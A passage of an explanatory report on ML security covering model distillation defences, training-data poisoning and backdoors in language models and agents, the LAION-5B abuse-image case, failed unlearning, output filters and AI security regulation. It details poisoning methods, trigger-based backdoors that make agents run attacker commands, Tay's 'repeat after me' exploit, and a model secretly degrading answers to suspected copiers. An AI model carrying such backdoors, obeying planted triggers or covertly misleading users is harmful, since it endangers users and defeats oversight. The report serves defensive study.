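The most disputed measure is giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would secretly do this for requests that seemed aimed at developing a leading language model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that academic researchers could no longer test the model reliably and that customers could not know whether they were getting its real answers. Within about a day, Anthropic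 dropped the secrecy and said it would openly switch such users to an older model.

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This makes sense because a distiller would notice a refusal and open another account, but may train on bad answers for weeks. The provider must identify distillers very accurately, because honest users who receive altered answers have no reason to complain, and the provider may never discover its mistake.

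Safeguards added late can still have a large effect. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claimed in October that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company also gave up significant revenue by refusing the traffic. This suggests that providers might also delay such defences because distillers are paying customers until someone identifies them.

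The results come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company does not know how long the safeguards will remain effective. EconoTimes describes part of the improvement as a drop in reasoning extracted through Anthropic's own platform. This measure would not count conversations bought from other people. A 99% reduction in Alibaba's exchanges would still leave about 1.5 million over three months, ten times the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

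### What nobody can take back

When a provider bans an account, the distiller keeps the answers already collected and any model trained on them. The provider can sue or complain to a government, but it cannot change the copy or control how people use it. Anthropic warns that a copy is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because Anthropic runs some of those safeguards, such as filters and account bans, outside the model, so a distiller who collects only answers does not obtain them.

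The commercial loss is not always permanent. MiniMax's reported rush to the newest Claude suggests that a copy of an older model is worth much less once a better one appears. A team that was too late to protect one model can therefore still protect its successor by adding defences before release. These later defences do less for safety, because an old copy that can help someone write malicious software can still do so after better models appear.

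A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy, compress or retrain the model, and can no longer watch for abuse, limit queries or close an account. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts running models with standard instructions to ignore safety restrictions, and the models' developers had no way to stop them.

Publishing weights can still be reasonable. SentinelLABS acknowledges that open models allow research and uses that hosted services cannot match, and someone who runs one at home does not have to trust a company like DeepSeek with private conversations. But a developer who publishes weights cannot later add the kind of security that Anthropic and OpenAI added to their interfaces. If the developer corrects a weakness, each user has to choose to install the new version, and an attacker can keep using the old one.

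## Tainted training data found after training

Deleting a bad record after training does not change the model, as with a false label in the spam filter's data. It also does not remove the record from copies of the dataset that other people have downloaded. Some bad records come from an attacker, which is called poisoning. Others are harmful or unlawful material that a program gathered from the web because nobody checked what it was collecting. Both kinds enter during data collection, and the team may discover them only after release.

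The standard for a successful repair depends on how the tainted data got into the training set. Poisoning is repaired once the planted behaviour is gone. Unlawful images collected by accident may not visibly affect the model, but possessing them can be a crime, and each new copy harms the people in them again. Attackers also try to disguise their data, whereas material collected by accident is often easy to recognise on inspection.

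### Did Tay learn from its users?

Tay is the best-known example of poisoning, although it is less certain that anyone poisoned it. The case may be why organisations told Microsoft's interviewers that they feared poisoning most.

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 in the character of a young American. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay had posted racist and sexist abuse and Microsoft had taken it offline. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made "a critical oversight" about this kind. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills,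 according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

Neither statement explains how the attack worked. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reports that a user who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay post the rest of the message. Tay would repeat the words without any change to its weights, so this is not poisoning. Microsoft could fix it by removing one command.

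If Tay also trained on its conversations, the abuse became training data and could have surfaced in replies to people who had never asked for it. eWeek says that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Even original insults don't prove that Tay learned from its users, because the model could have picked up abusive language from the data Microsoft trained it on before release, or borrowed words from earlier in the same conversation. Someone could settle the question by sending the same harmless messages to the versions from the first and last hours, but no such comparison seems to be public. Users almost certainly made Tay repeat abuse, and it is plausible but unproven that they also changed the model.

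Microsoft accidentally released Tay again on 30 March during a test. By then, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, engineers had stopped it from making racist and sexist remarks. It posted about drugs instead, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and Microsoft shut it down a second time.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, published the LAION-5B dataset in 2022. It contains more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, but not the images themselves. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion, whose maker, Stability AI, had helped fund the dataset.

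In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. Its chief technologist, David Thiel, wrote the full report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* summarises the method. The researchers mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They did not view the material themselves. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

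The group's summary reports hundreds of known images. The Decoder reports at least 1,008, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* says this was about a third of more than 3,000 suspected cases. The true number is probably higher, because fingerprints can match only images that someone has already found and recorded.

The confirmed images were about one in every five million. A person looking at one image per second would need almost 160 years to get through the dataset, so nobody could have found them by eye. But LAION could have used automated matching when it built the dataset, and the observatory recommends that anyone collecting images in future do so at that stage. 404 Media found messages on LAION's public chat server showing that LAION's leaders had known such material might end up in their datasets.

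LAION took LAION-5B offline and planned to finish a safety review in the second half of January 2024. It released the dataset again in August 2024 with thousands of links removed.

The cleaning protected people who downloaded LAION-5B afterwards but did not change earlier copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION also had no control over the smaller datasets that other people had built from LAION-5B. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group asked the owners of those datasets to delete them or have them cleaned.

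The models did not change, and nobody could recall the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers. The Stanford group therefore asked download sites to stop offering older versions, especially those that lacked safeguards and were often used to generate abusive images.

Nobody knows how much the images contributed to what the models can do. Hendrix (2023), introducing an interview with Thiel, says only that the finding raises concerns that the images helped generators produce realistic abuse imagery. A generator that has learned separately from pictures of children and from pornography might combine the two. Removing the 1,008 images would then leave much of the ability in place, though the case for removing them does not depend on their effect on the models. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the images, which is illegal.

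### When a link leads to a different picture

A dataset made of links has another weakness, because the people who compile it do not control the websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could use this. Website owners rent their addresses, and if a rental lapses, anyone can take over the address and replace the pictures. The dataset still lists the same links and captions, so anyone who downloads it later gets the new pictures.

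At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 to gain control of about 41,000 of the roughly 408 million images (0.01%) in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset. To test whether so small a share could do damage, Carlini and colleagues used their own computers to simulate an attack with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They chose images with useful captions on sites that would have cost up to $1,000 in total. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

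Datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia had a similar weakness. Moderators usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have tampered with 6.5% of English articles this way without intervention from Wikipedia, which would probably have blocked the attacker's accounts or limited their edits.

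Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought addresses to poison two of the image datasets and found none. The closest case was a speculator who had bought an address and was showing advertisements on it.

Their remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. The dataset's compiler publishes a hash for each image, and whoever downloads the image recalculates the hash and discards the image if the two differ. Six datasets adopted the check, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, and the most popular download program gained an option to run it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes.

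Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, which gives teams a reason to leave it off.

A hash also confirms only that a file is the one the dataset's compiler indexed. An abuse image that was already at its address when LAION recorded the link would pass. PhotoDNA recognises known abuse images even after small changes, but it cannot detect when one ordinary picture has replaced another. A team that wants protection from both deliberate and accidental contamination needs to run both checks before training.

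### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers long assumed that poisoning a large language model would take a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%, so the growth of training data would protect developers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

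The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which linked a trigger phrase to random tokens. A model that learned the link would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Including runs that varied the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

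The backdoor formed at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table's last two columns give the number of documents an attacker would have needed if the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, first the share that worked on the smallest model and then 0.1%.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents for a 0.0035% share | Documents for a 0.1% share |
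|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 830 | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 154,800 |

One person could write 250 web pages, but 154,800 would take an organised campaign. If the pattern continues, bigger datasets also help the attacker, because they take in more of the web and so are more likely to include the same 250 pages.

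The spam filter suggests why the amount of clean data may matter so little. Suppose the filter also counts a nonsense word, *c*, with its own weight *w*, so the score becomes 2*a* − *b* + *wc* − 0.5. In training, each message changes *w* in proportion to its *c*. Ordinary messages have a *c* of zero, so they don't change *w*, however many there are. If 250 spam messages contain the word and are labelled "legitimate", they lower *w* by about the same amount in a small dataset as in a huge one.

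Clean data would dilute a cruder attack. If the 250 false labels are on plain sales talk at (1, 0), correctly labeled examples at the same point contradict them. With 1,000 correct examples, a fifth of the labels there are false, and the filter would learn to give such a message about an 80% probability of being spam. With 100,000, the probability would be 99.75%. A language model is far more complicated than this filter. Souly and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

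Gibberish output is a fairly minor harm, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it in a model straight after its main training. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted during main training survive the later stages, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe.

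In the one test of something more harmful, the researchers planted a backdoor during the later training of an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because attackers' main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee that one page got in could make that page longer. This argument is reasonable for text from the open web but weaker for datasets that publish their list of links, because the attack that Carlini and colleagues described guarantees that everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the attacker's content.

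### What the 2026 studies add

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned text. They then put the models through a full course of further training, using only clean data, to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine.

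When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the backdoor survived. In the largest model, an ordinary-looking piece of text triggered it at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of symbols. The poisoning did not show up in tests of general ability, where the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

A 0.1% share was about half a million documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, and used the rare trigger, the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of requests. The rate for a single attempt was therefore between 0.04% and 1.4%. This result comes from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so chance clearly affected both. Still, nobody has shown that 250 documents can make a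 finished agent do serious harm.

The experiment cannot show whether such a backdoor depends on the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data, because all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable at a given level of poisoning. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest.

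For other kinds of poison, the share of poisoned examples does seem to matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden fondness for a country or a person by training them on short, innocent-looking answers written by another model with that fondness. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is the same 40% share. Each answer may carry only a faint trace of the bias, which clean answers can dilute as honest labels do in the spam filter.

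In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage instead of a hidden trigger, measuring how much worse models became at predicting clean text. This damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data. Smooth mathematical models predict that it grows as the square of the share, so that doubling the share would quadruple the damage, but the observed exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

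The near-constant number therefore applies to backdoors with a rare trigger and a simple response. It does not mean that 250 bad documents are enough to cause every kind of damage to a model.

### Filtering the data and training again

The most thorough repair is to remove the bad data and train a new model without it, but this depends on finding the data. Developers can use fingerprints to find known abuse images and hashes to find files that have changed. If they discover a backdoor, they may at least be able to search the training text for its trigger.

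Without such a clue, the search may fail. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning their poisoned data, and none reliably removed the effect. In one, a language model given a full description of the attack judged which answers to discard. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. However, most of their datasets contained only poisoned answers, which is an unusually hard case for a filter.

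Because so few documents can plant a backdoor, Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly all of them. An imperfect filter can still help. If it catches 60% of 250 documents, 100 remain, which was too few in the gibberish experiment. The attacker would have to plant 625 to get 250 through, or 5,000 if the filter catches 95%. But the filter helps in this way only if it misses documents at random. If it misses everything written in one style, an attacker can write all the documents in that style. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, with nothing in its format for a filter to recognise.

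Retraining also costs far more than the attack. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token. Suppose a rented chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2.50 an hour.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Chip hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 30 | $75 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 14,000 | $35,000 |
| 130 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.4 million | $3.5 million |

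Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text costs a hundred times as much. The cost of renting computers excludes salaries, failed runs and the later training, which the team also has to repeat. If 250 tainted documents are enough at every model size, tainting a larger model takes the attacker no extra work, even though retraining it costs the developer more.

Going back to a saved version of the model can reduce the cost of retraining, as it did when Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026. It helps less when the poisoned documents are spread through the whole dataset. If there are 250 of them in random order, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the training, so going back to a version from before any poison saves almost nothing. But a model that is 40% of the way through has trained on only about 100 of them. Resuming from there with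 filtered data might prevent the backdoor and save 40% of the hardware rental cost, although Souly and colleagues did not try it. This shortcut would not be acceptable for abuse images, because the model would still have trained on some of them.

### Changing the finished model

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new data, is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the ordinary-looking trigger activated the backdoor in the largest model on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean training and on 92.7% after the last. With the rare trigger, the figure fell only from 13.1% to 10.5%. The clean examples taught the model how to use a computer but never contradicted what it had learned about the trigger.

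Souly and colleagues had slightly better results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. They think that enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. Adding examples that contain the trigger and show the right response can be more effective, but a team that only suspects a backdoor doesn't know what trigger to include.

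Unlearning is a family of methods that try to give a finished model the weights it would have had without certain data. One exact version works only if the developer split the data into parts before training and trained a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers, and if a record turns out to be bad, only the model trained on it needs retraining. With 20 equal parts, retraining takes a twentieth of the work, but each model learns from less data, and the combined answers are usually less accurate than those of a single model trained on all of it.

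Approximate methods adjust the weights of an ordinary model after training, for example by training it further to do badly on the unwanted records. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that they did not remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers or language models, even with a fairly generous computing budget. The researchers had specified which records to forget. In practice, a team may know only some of them, so the results would probably be worse. Pham and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with image generators in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, where concepts that developers had supposedly erased could still be recovered.

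### Blocking the output

An output filter stops certain answers from reaching the user. Like other changes to the software around a model, it is quick to add, but it blocks only what its designers thought of. For example, Tay's posts about drugs got past controls aimed at racism and sexism.

Filters work better when the harmful result has a recognisable form. An agent with the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted has to run a command, whatever the trigger. A separate program can check each command before it runs, confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, or ask a person to approve risky steps. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They did not measure how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

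A filter that uses machine learning can itself be attacked. In one simulation, Carlini and colleagues poisoned the kind of model that Stable Diffusion's safety filter relies on. The filter then marked a chosen harmless picture as unsafe in more than 90% of trials.

The developer also has to control where the filter runs. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can switch its safety filter off.

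## Rules that require security before deployment, and whether practice has followed

A developer can check training images against known abuse material, or decide what an interface returns, before anyone outside uses the model. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have tried to make such early work normal. Three of their four main documents are voluntary. The fourth, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, is law, but developers don't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest.

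### Advice from 18 countries

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, a US agency with a similar role, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which security agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines acknowledge that security "can often be a secondary consideration" when development is fast, and they spread the security work over four stages.

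During design, a team lists the threats to its system and chooses outputs that are useful without giving an attacker unnecessary detail. For the spam filter, that could mean returning only the verdict, which raises the number of queries needed to copy it from three to about twenty. The team also considers adversarial training while choosing a model. During development, it checks its suppliers and records where the training data came from. It releases the system only after a security evaluation, such as an attack by a red team. Once the system is running, the team monitors the inputs, if necessary with a detector for adversarial examples.

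This order puts most defences at the stage where they need the least work. But CISA (2023) describes the contents of the guidelines as "suggestions and mitigations", and the agencies expect each organisation to choose those that fit its threats. They also accept that shortcuts taken for speed are not always bad, provided the team tracks them from the earliest stages. A start-up that tests an idea internally before securing it could therefore claim to be following the guidelines.

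NCSC and CISA are clearer about who is responsible for security than most practitioners were in interviews. They want companies that supply AI components to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because customers usually cannot see or judge the risks. They also list free tools for testing models, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but none of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of any such tool.

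### A code that divides the work

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) develops this advice into 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so an organisation has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows the code.

The code assigns each principle to one or more roles. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the data. If a bank buys a fraud detector, the vendor is the developer and the bank is the system operator. The vendor has to test the detector before releasing it, and the bank has to test it again, with the vendor's help, before using it. Inside the bank, though, the data scientists and the security team could each leave the testing to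 the other, because the roles belong mostly to organisations and not to particular employees.

The drafters expected developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. They therefore require developers who use public data to document where it came from, and recommend recording at least the web address and the date of collection. If an attacker takes over a website and replaces its pictures, a developer with good records can quickly see whether it downloaded the pictures before or after the attack. The records make poisoned data quicker to find but do not keep it out, and a developer who downloaded the pictures after the attack may still have to retrain.

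The rules on model extraction are weaker. Developers who offer an interface to their model must apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries, but they are only advised to check whether the model's answers let users reverse-engineer it. A rate limit would not stop someone who needs three queries, or a company that spreads its queries over 24,000 accounts.

No known defence stops all adversarial examples, so nobody can fully meet the code's requirement that developers and operators ensure their systems withstand adversarial attacks. A later provision states that AI systems remain riskier than other software even with controls in place. Operators may also consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. The fraud-detector firm that would bear only a third of the loss could therefore document its calculation, decline the defence and still claim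 to follow the code.

In the government's consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a standard. People who answer a consultation about AI security probably care about it more than most, so this figure does not show how many companies will follow the code or the standard.

### From British code to European standard

ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the EU recognises, turned the code's 13 principles into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish it. The deadline applies to those bodies and does not oblige any company to follow the standard.

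A voluntary standard can still change behaviour if customers insist on it. A bank that cannot judge a fraud detector's resistance to poisoning could contractually require the vendor to prove compliance with EN 304 223. Both sides would need an agreed way to check compliance, but ETSI was still developing its assessment method in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The UK government was still trying to persuade more companies to adopt the standard.

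Security rules for consumer devices are a possible precedent for the AI code. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes an ETSI testing method for internet-connected products. Manufacturers can use such tests to obtain a security label, such as the one Germany introduced in December 2021 for broadband routers and email services. Shoppers who know nothing about security can recognise a label, so makers of secure routers may be able to charge more. In 2018, Britain's rules for internet-connected devices also began as a voluntary code. ETSI based a standard on it, and in 2024 a few of its provisions, including a ban on universal default passwords, became compulsory there. The AI code may take the same route, but resistance to adversarial examples is much harder to check than a default password.

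ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as a support for the cybersecurity provisions of the AI Act and promises businesses lower compliance costs. ETSI has an obvious interest in promoting its own standard, but it acknowledges that a committee of the other two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. Those standards matter more legally, because regulators presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows a standard that the European Commission has formally accepted for this purpose. ETSI does not claim that EN 304 223 has this status.

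### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the only binding requirements among the four documents, and it applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and controlling critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. An ordinary spam filter is not on the list. The Act also exempts fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring, so the fraud detector in the earlier example is probably not covered either.

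High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph of the article covers errors and faults, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other software, and another covers attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial causes of unexpected outputs and natural ones, such as a change in the incoming data. A team that has tested its recruitment model on applications from last year and this year has prepared for natural change, but it does not yet know what happens when applicants work out which phrases raise their scores.

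The paragraph on attacks lists poisoning of training data, poisoning of ready-made components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". Developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". This wording sensibly lets a low-value system go without an expensive defence, but it also lets a reluctant developer argue that a measure isn't appropriate.

The list doesn't include model extraction. The paragraph begins by requiring resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying a model alters none of these, though lawyers could count it as a confidentiality attack because the weights are secret. Leaving extraction out would be defensible in a law meant to protect the public, because the owner of a copied model bears most of the loss and already has a reason to prevent it.

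| Attack | 2023 guidelines | UK code | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Reveal no unnecessary detail; guard the interface | Control attacks through the interface; preferably check what the answers reveal | Not named |
| Adversarial examples | Consider adversarial training; watch inputs after release | Design the system to withstand them | Prevent, detect and respond where appropriate |
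| Poisoning | Check data; document its sources | Check data; document where public data came from | Prevent, detect and respond where appropriate |

### New dates for the high-risk rules

Developers were originally due to comply with Article 15 from August 2026, or from August 2027 if their AI was part of a regulated product. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

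One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. While the Omnibus was still awaiting approval, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its *Conformity assessment guideline* to give companies practical advice until the standards arrived. Without the standards, a developer knows that its model must resist poisoning to an appropriate degree but not which test would satisfy an inspector. The postponement is reasonable on those grounds, but it also gives companies more than a year longer to release high-risk systems without complying.

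The Act also gives companies an incentive to release early. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company whose recruitment model is nearly finished in November 2027 can avoid the duties by launching it that month. It might then hesitate to redesign the model, even to add a defence, because a significant change would end the exemption.

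### Which causes of delay the rules address

Security comes late partly because nobody is responsible for it, other people bear the losses, and buyers cannot tell whether a product is secure. A rule that only informs developers does not address these causes.

| Document | Binding? | Who has to act | Moves losses to the developer? | Helps buyers judge security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | No | Provider | No | Asks for honesty about limits |
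| UK code | No | Developer, operator or data custodian | No | Asks developers to share test results with operators |
| EN 304 223 | No | Same roles as the code | Only through contracts | Could, once buyers trust a common test |
| Article 15 | From December 2027 | Provider | Partly, through fines | Partly, through the instructions for use |

Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but it doesn't require a similar statement about attacks. On its own, it would leave buyers able to compare little besides accuracy, as they are now. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. Until there are common tests, however, two vendors can both claim an "appropriate" level and mean different things. Ross Anderson objected to evaluators whom the vendor chooses and pays, but for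 most of the listed uses, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance before selling the system, with no outside evaluator required.

The possible fine is large. The compliance site behind myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the penalty for breaching Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Suppose that a lender's credit-scoring model had the same costs and risks as the fraud detector. The defence costs $120,000, and a lender that bears a third of the loss expects a benefit of $80,000, so it needs another $40,000 a year to change its mind. If the defence removed the danger of a fine of about $15 million, a yearly chance of 0.27% would be enough:

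0.0027 × $15,000,000 = $40,500

If the likely fine were only $500,000, the chance would have to be 8%.

A fine can also persuade a firm that doubts the defence. The firm that bears the whole loss but expects only a 1-point reduction from the defence sees a benefit of $30,000. A 0.6% yearly chance of the $15 million fine would add the other $90,000 needed to justify the defence. All of this assumes that inspectors can tell a working defence from a well-written explanation of why none was appropriate. If they can't, a firm can avoid the fine most cheaply by writing the explanation.

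### What the GDPR changed

An older law suggests that binding rules may not change practice much. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data in the EU, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Two years later, Boenisch and colleagues asked the 64 survey respondents who worked in EU countries how much the GDPR had changed their machine-learning workflow, and the majority answered "not at all".

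That answer partly reflects the kind of data these respondents worked with. More than a third used data unrelated to people, such as readings from machines, so the GDPR required no changes from them. Those who worked with personal data reported more change. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who worked with personal data would report the greater change about three times in four, counting ties as half. Even so, few people in this group described great changes.

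Some respondents may also have had no earlier workflow to compare with. More than half of the respondents in the full survey had worked with machine learning for one to three years, so many had started around when the law took effect or later. They could have followed its rules from their first day and still answered that nothing had changed.

In written comments, respondents described safer storage, encryption, anonymisation, more documentation and collecting less data. When asked what had changed, one wrote only "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Very few mentioned the model. One who did could no longer use many of the features (the measured properties of each record) that had gone into earlier models, and had to solve some problems differently. Another said that the law mattered more for collecting data than for training.

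Where the law applied to the model, practitioners often did not know how to comply. They most often mentioned the right to be forgotten, which lets people have their data deleted. Deleting a record from a database is simple but does not remove its influence on a trained model.

The GDPR therefore changed how companies handled data more than how they built models. Article 15 of the AI Act may not fail in the same way, because unlike the GDPR it lists attacks on models. But both laws share a weakness, which is that they require "appropriate" security. A company can meet that requirement with measures it already understands, and for most companies those are access controls and encryption.

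### Three surveys of practice

The earliest figure comes from a 2019 survey by O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and training courses. Help Net Security's *AI development has major security, privacy and ethical blind spots* reports that 73% of respondents did not check for security vulnerabilities during model building, while 55% took precautions against unexpected predictions and 35% checked for privacy problems. The article does not give the number of respondents or the exact question.

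The 73% probably overstates the neglect. Only 27% of the organisations had AI projects in production that earned revenue, 54% were still evaluating the technology or testing an idea, and 19% had not started. If people from the last group answered the question about checks, some of them had no model to check. Many of the others may have been delaying security work at the stage when delay makes most sense. O'Reilly's chief data scientist recommended closing the skills gap, and O'Reilly offers courses for that purpose. The advice may be right, but the respondents named cultural resistance as the greatest obstacle.

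The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, produced with the consultancy Accenture, includes a survey question closer to what the new rules require. Among the executives and heads of security surveyed, 37% said in the 2025 edition that their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, and 64% said so in the 2026 edition.

The Forum presents these figures as a trend, and a rise of 27 percentage points in a year is too large to dismiss, but different people answered each time, so part of the rise may come from the sample. Accenture sells security advice, so it benefits when companies worry about a gap, though it gains less from reporting that the gap has narrowed. The rules are at most one cause of the rise. The UK published its code in January 2025, ETSI adopted its standard only that December, and Article 15 did not yet apply.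 Companies were also buying many more AI tools and reading about more incidents, either of which could have prompted them to check security.

O'Reilly's 2019 figure of 27% can't be combined with these two to show steady progress, because O'Reilly asked about checks while people were building models, and the Forum asked about tools that an organisation was about to use, many of them bought from someone else.

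For the 2025 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group (about 76 of 78 organisations) lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% applies only to organisations that reported such a breach, not to companies in general. IBM sells security products, including ones that control access.

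The figure also doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches. If 97% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked these controls, having them would have made no visible difference. The controls are still worth having, as the open Ollama servers showed, but they do not stop ML-specific attacks by someone with an ordinary account.

### A process is not a test

An organisation can truthfully report that it has a process for assessing AI tools even if nobody has tested a model by attacking it. For example, a bank might send the vendor of a fraud detector a form with questions about whether the vendor encrypts its data, where its servers are and how its employees log in. If the answers are good, the bank's head of security can report in the next survey that the bank assesses its AI tools, even though nobody has checked whether a customer could quickly copy the detector.

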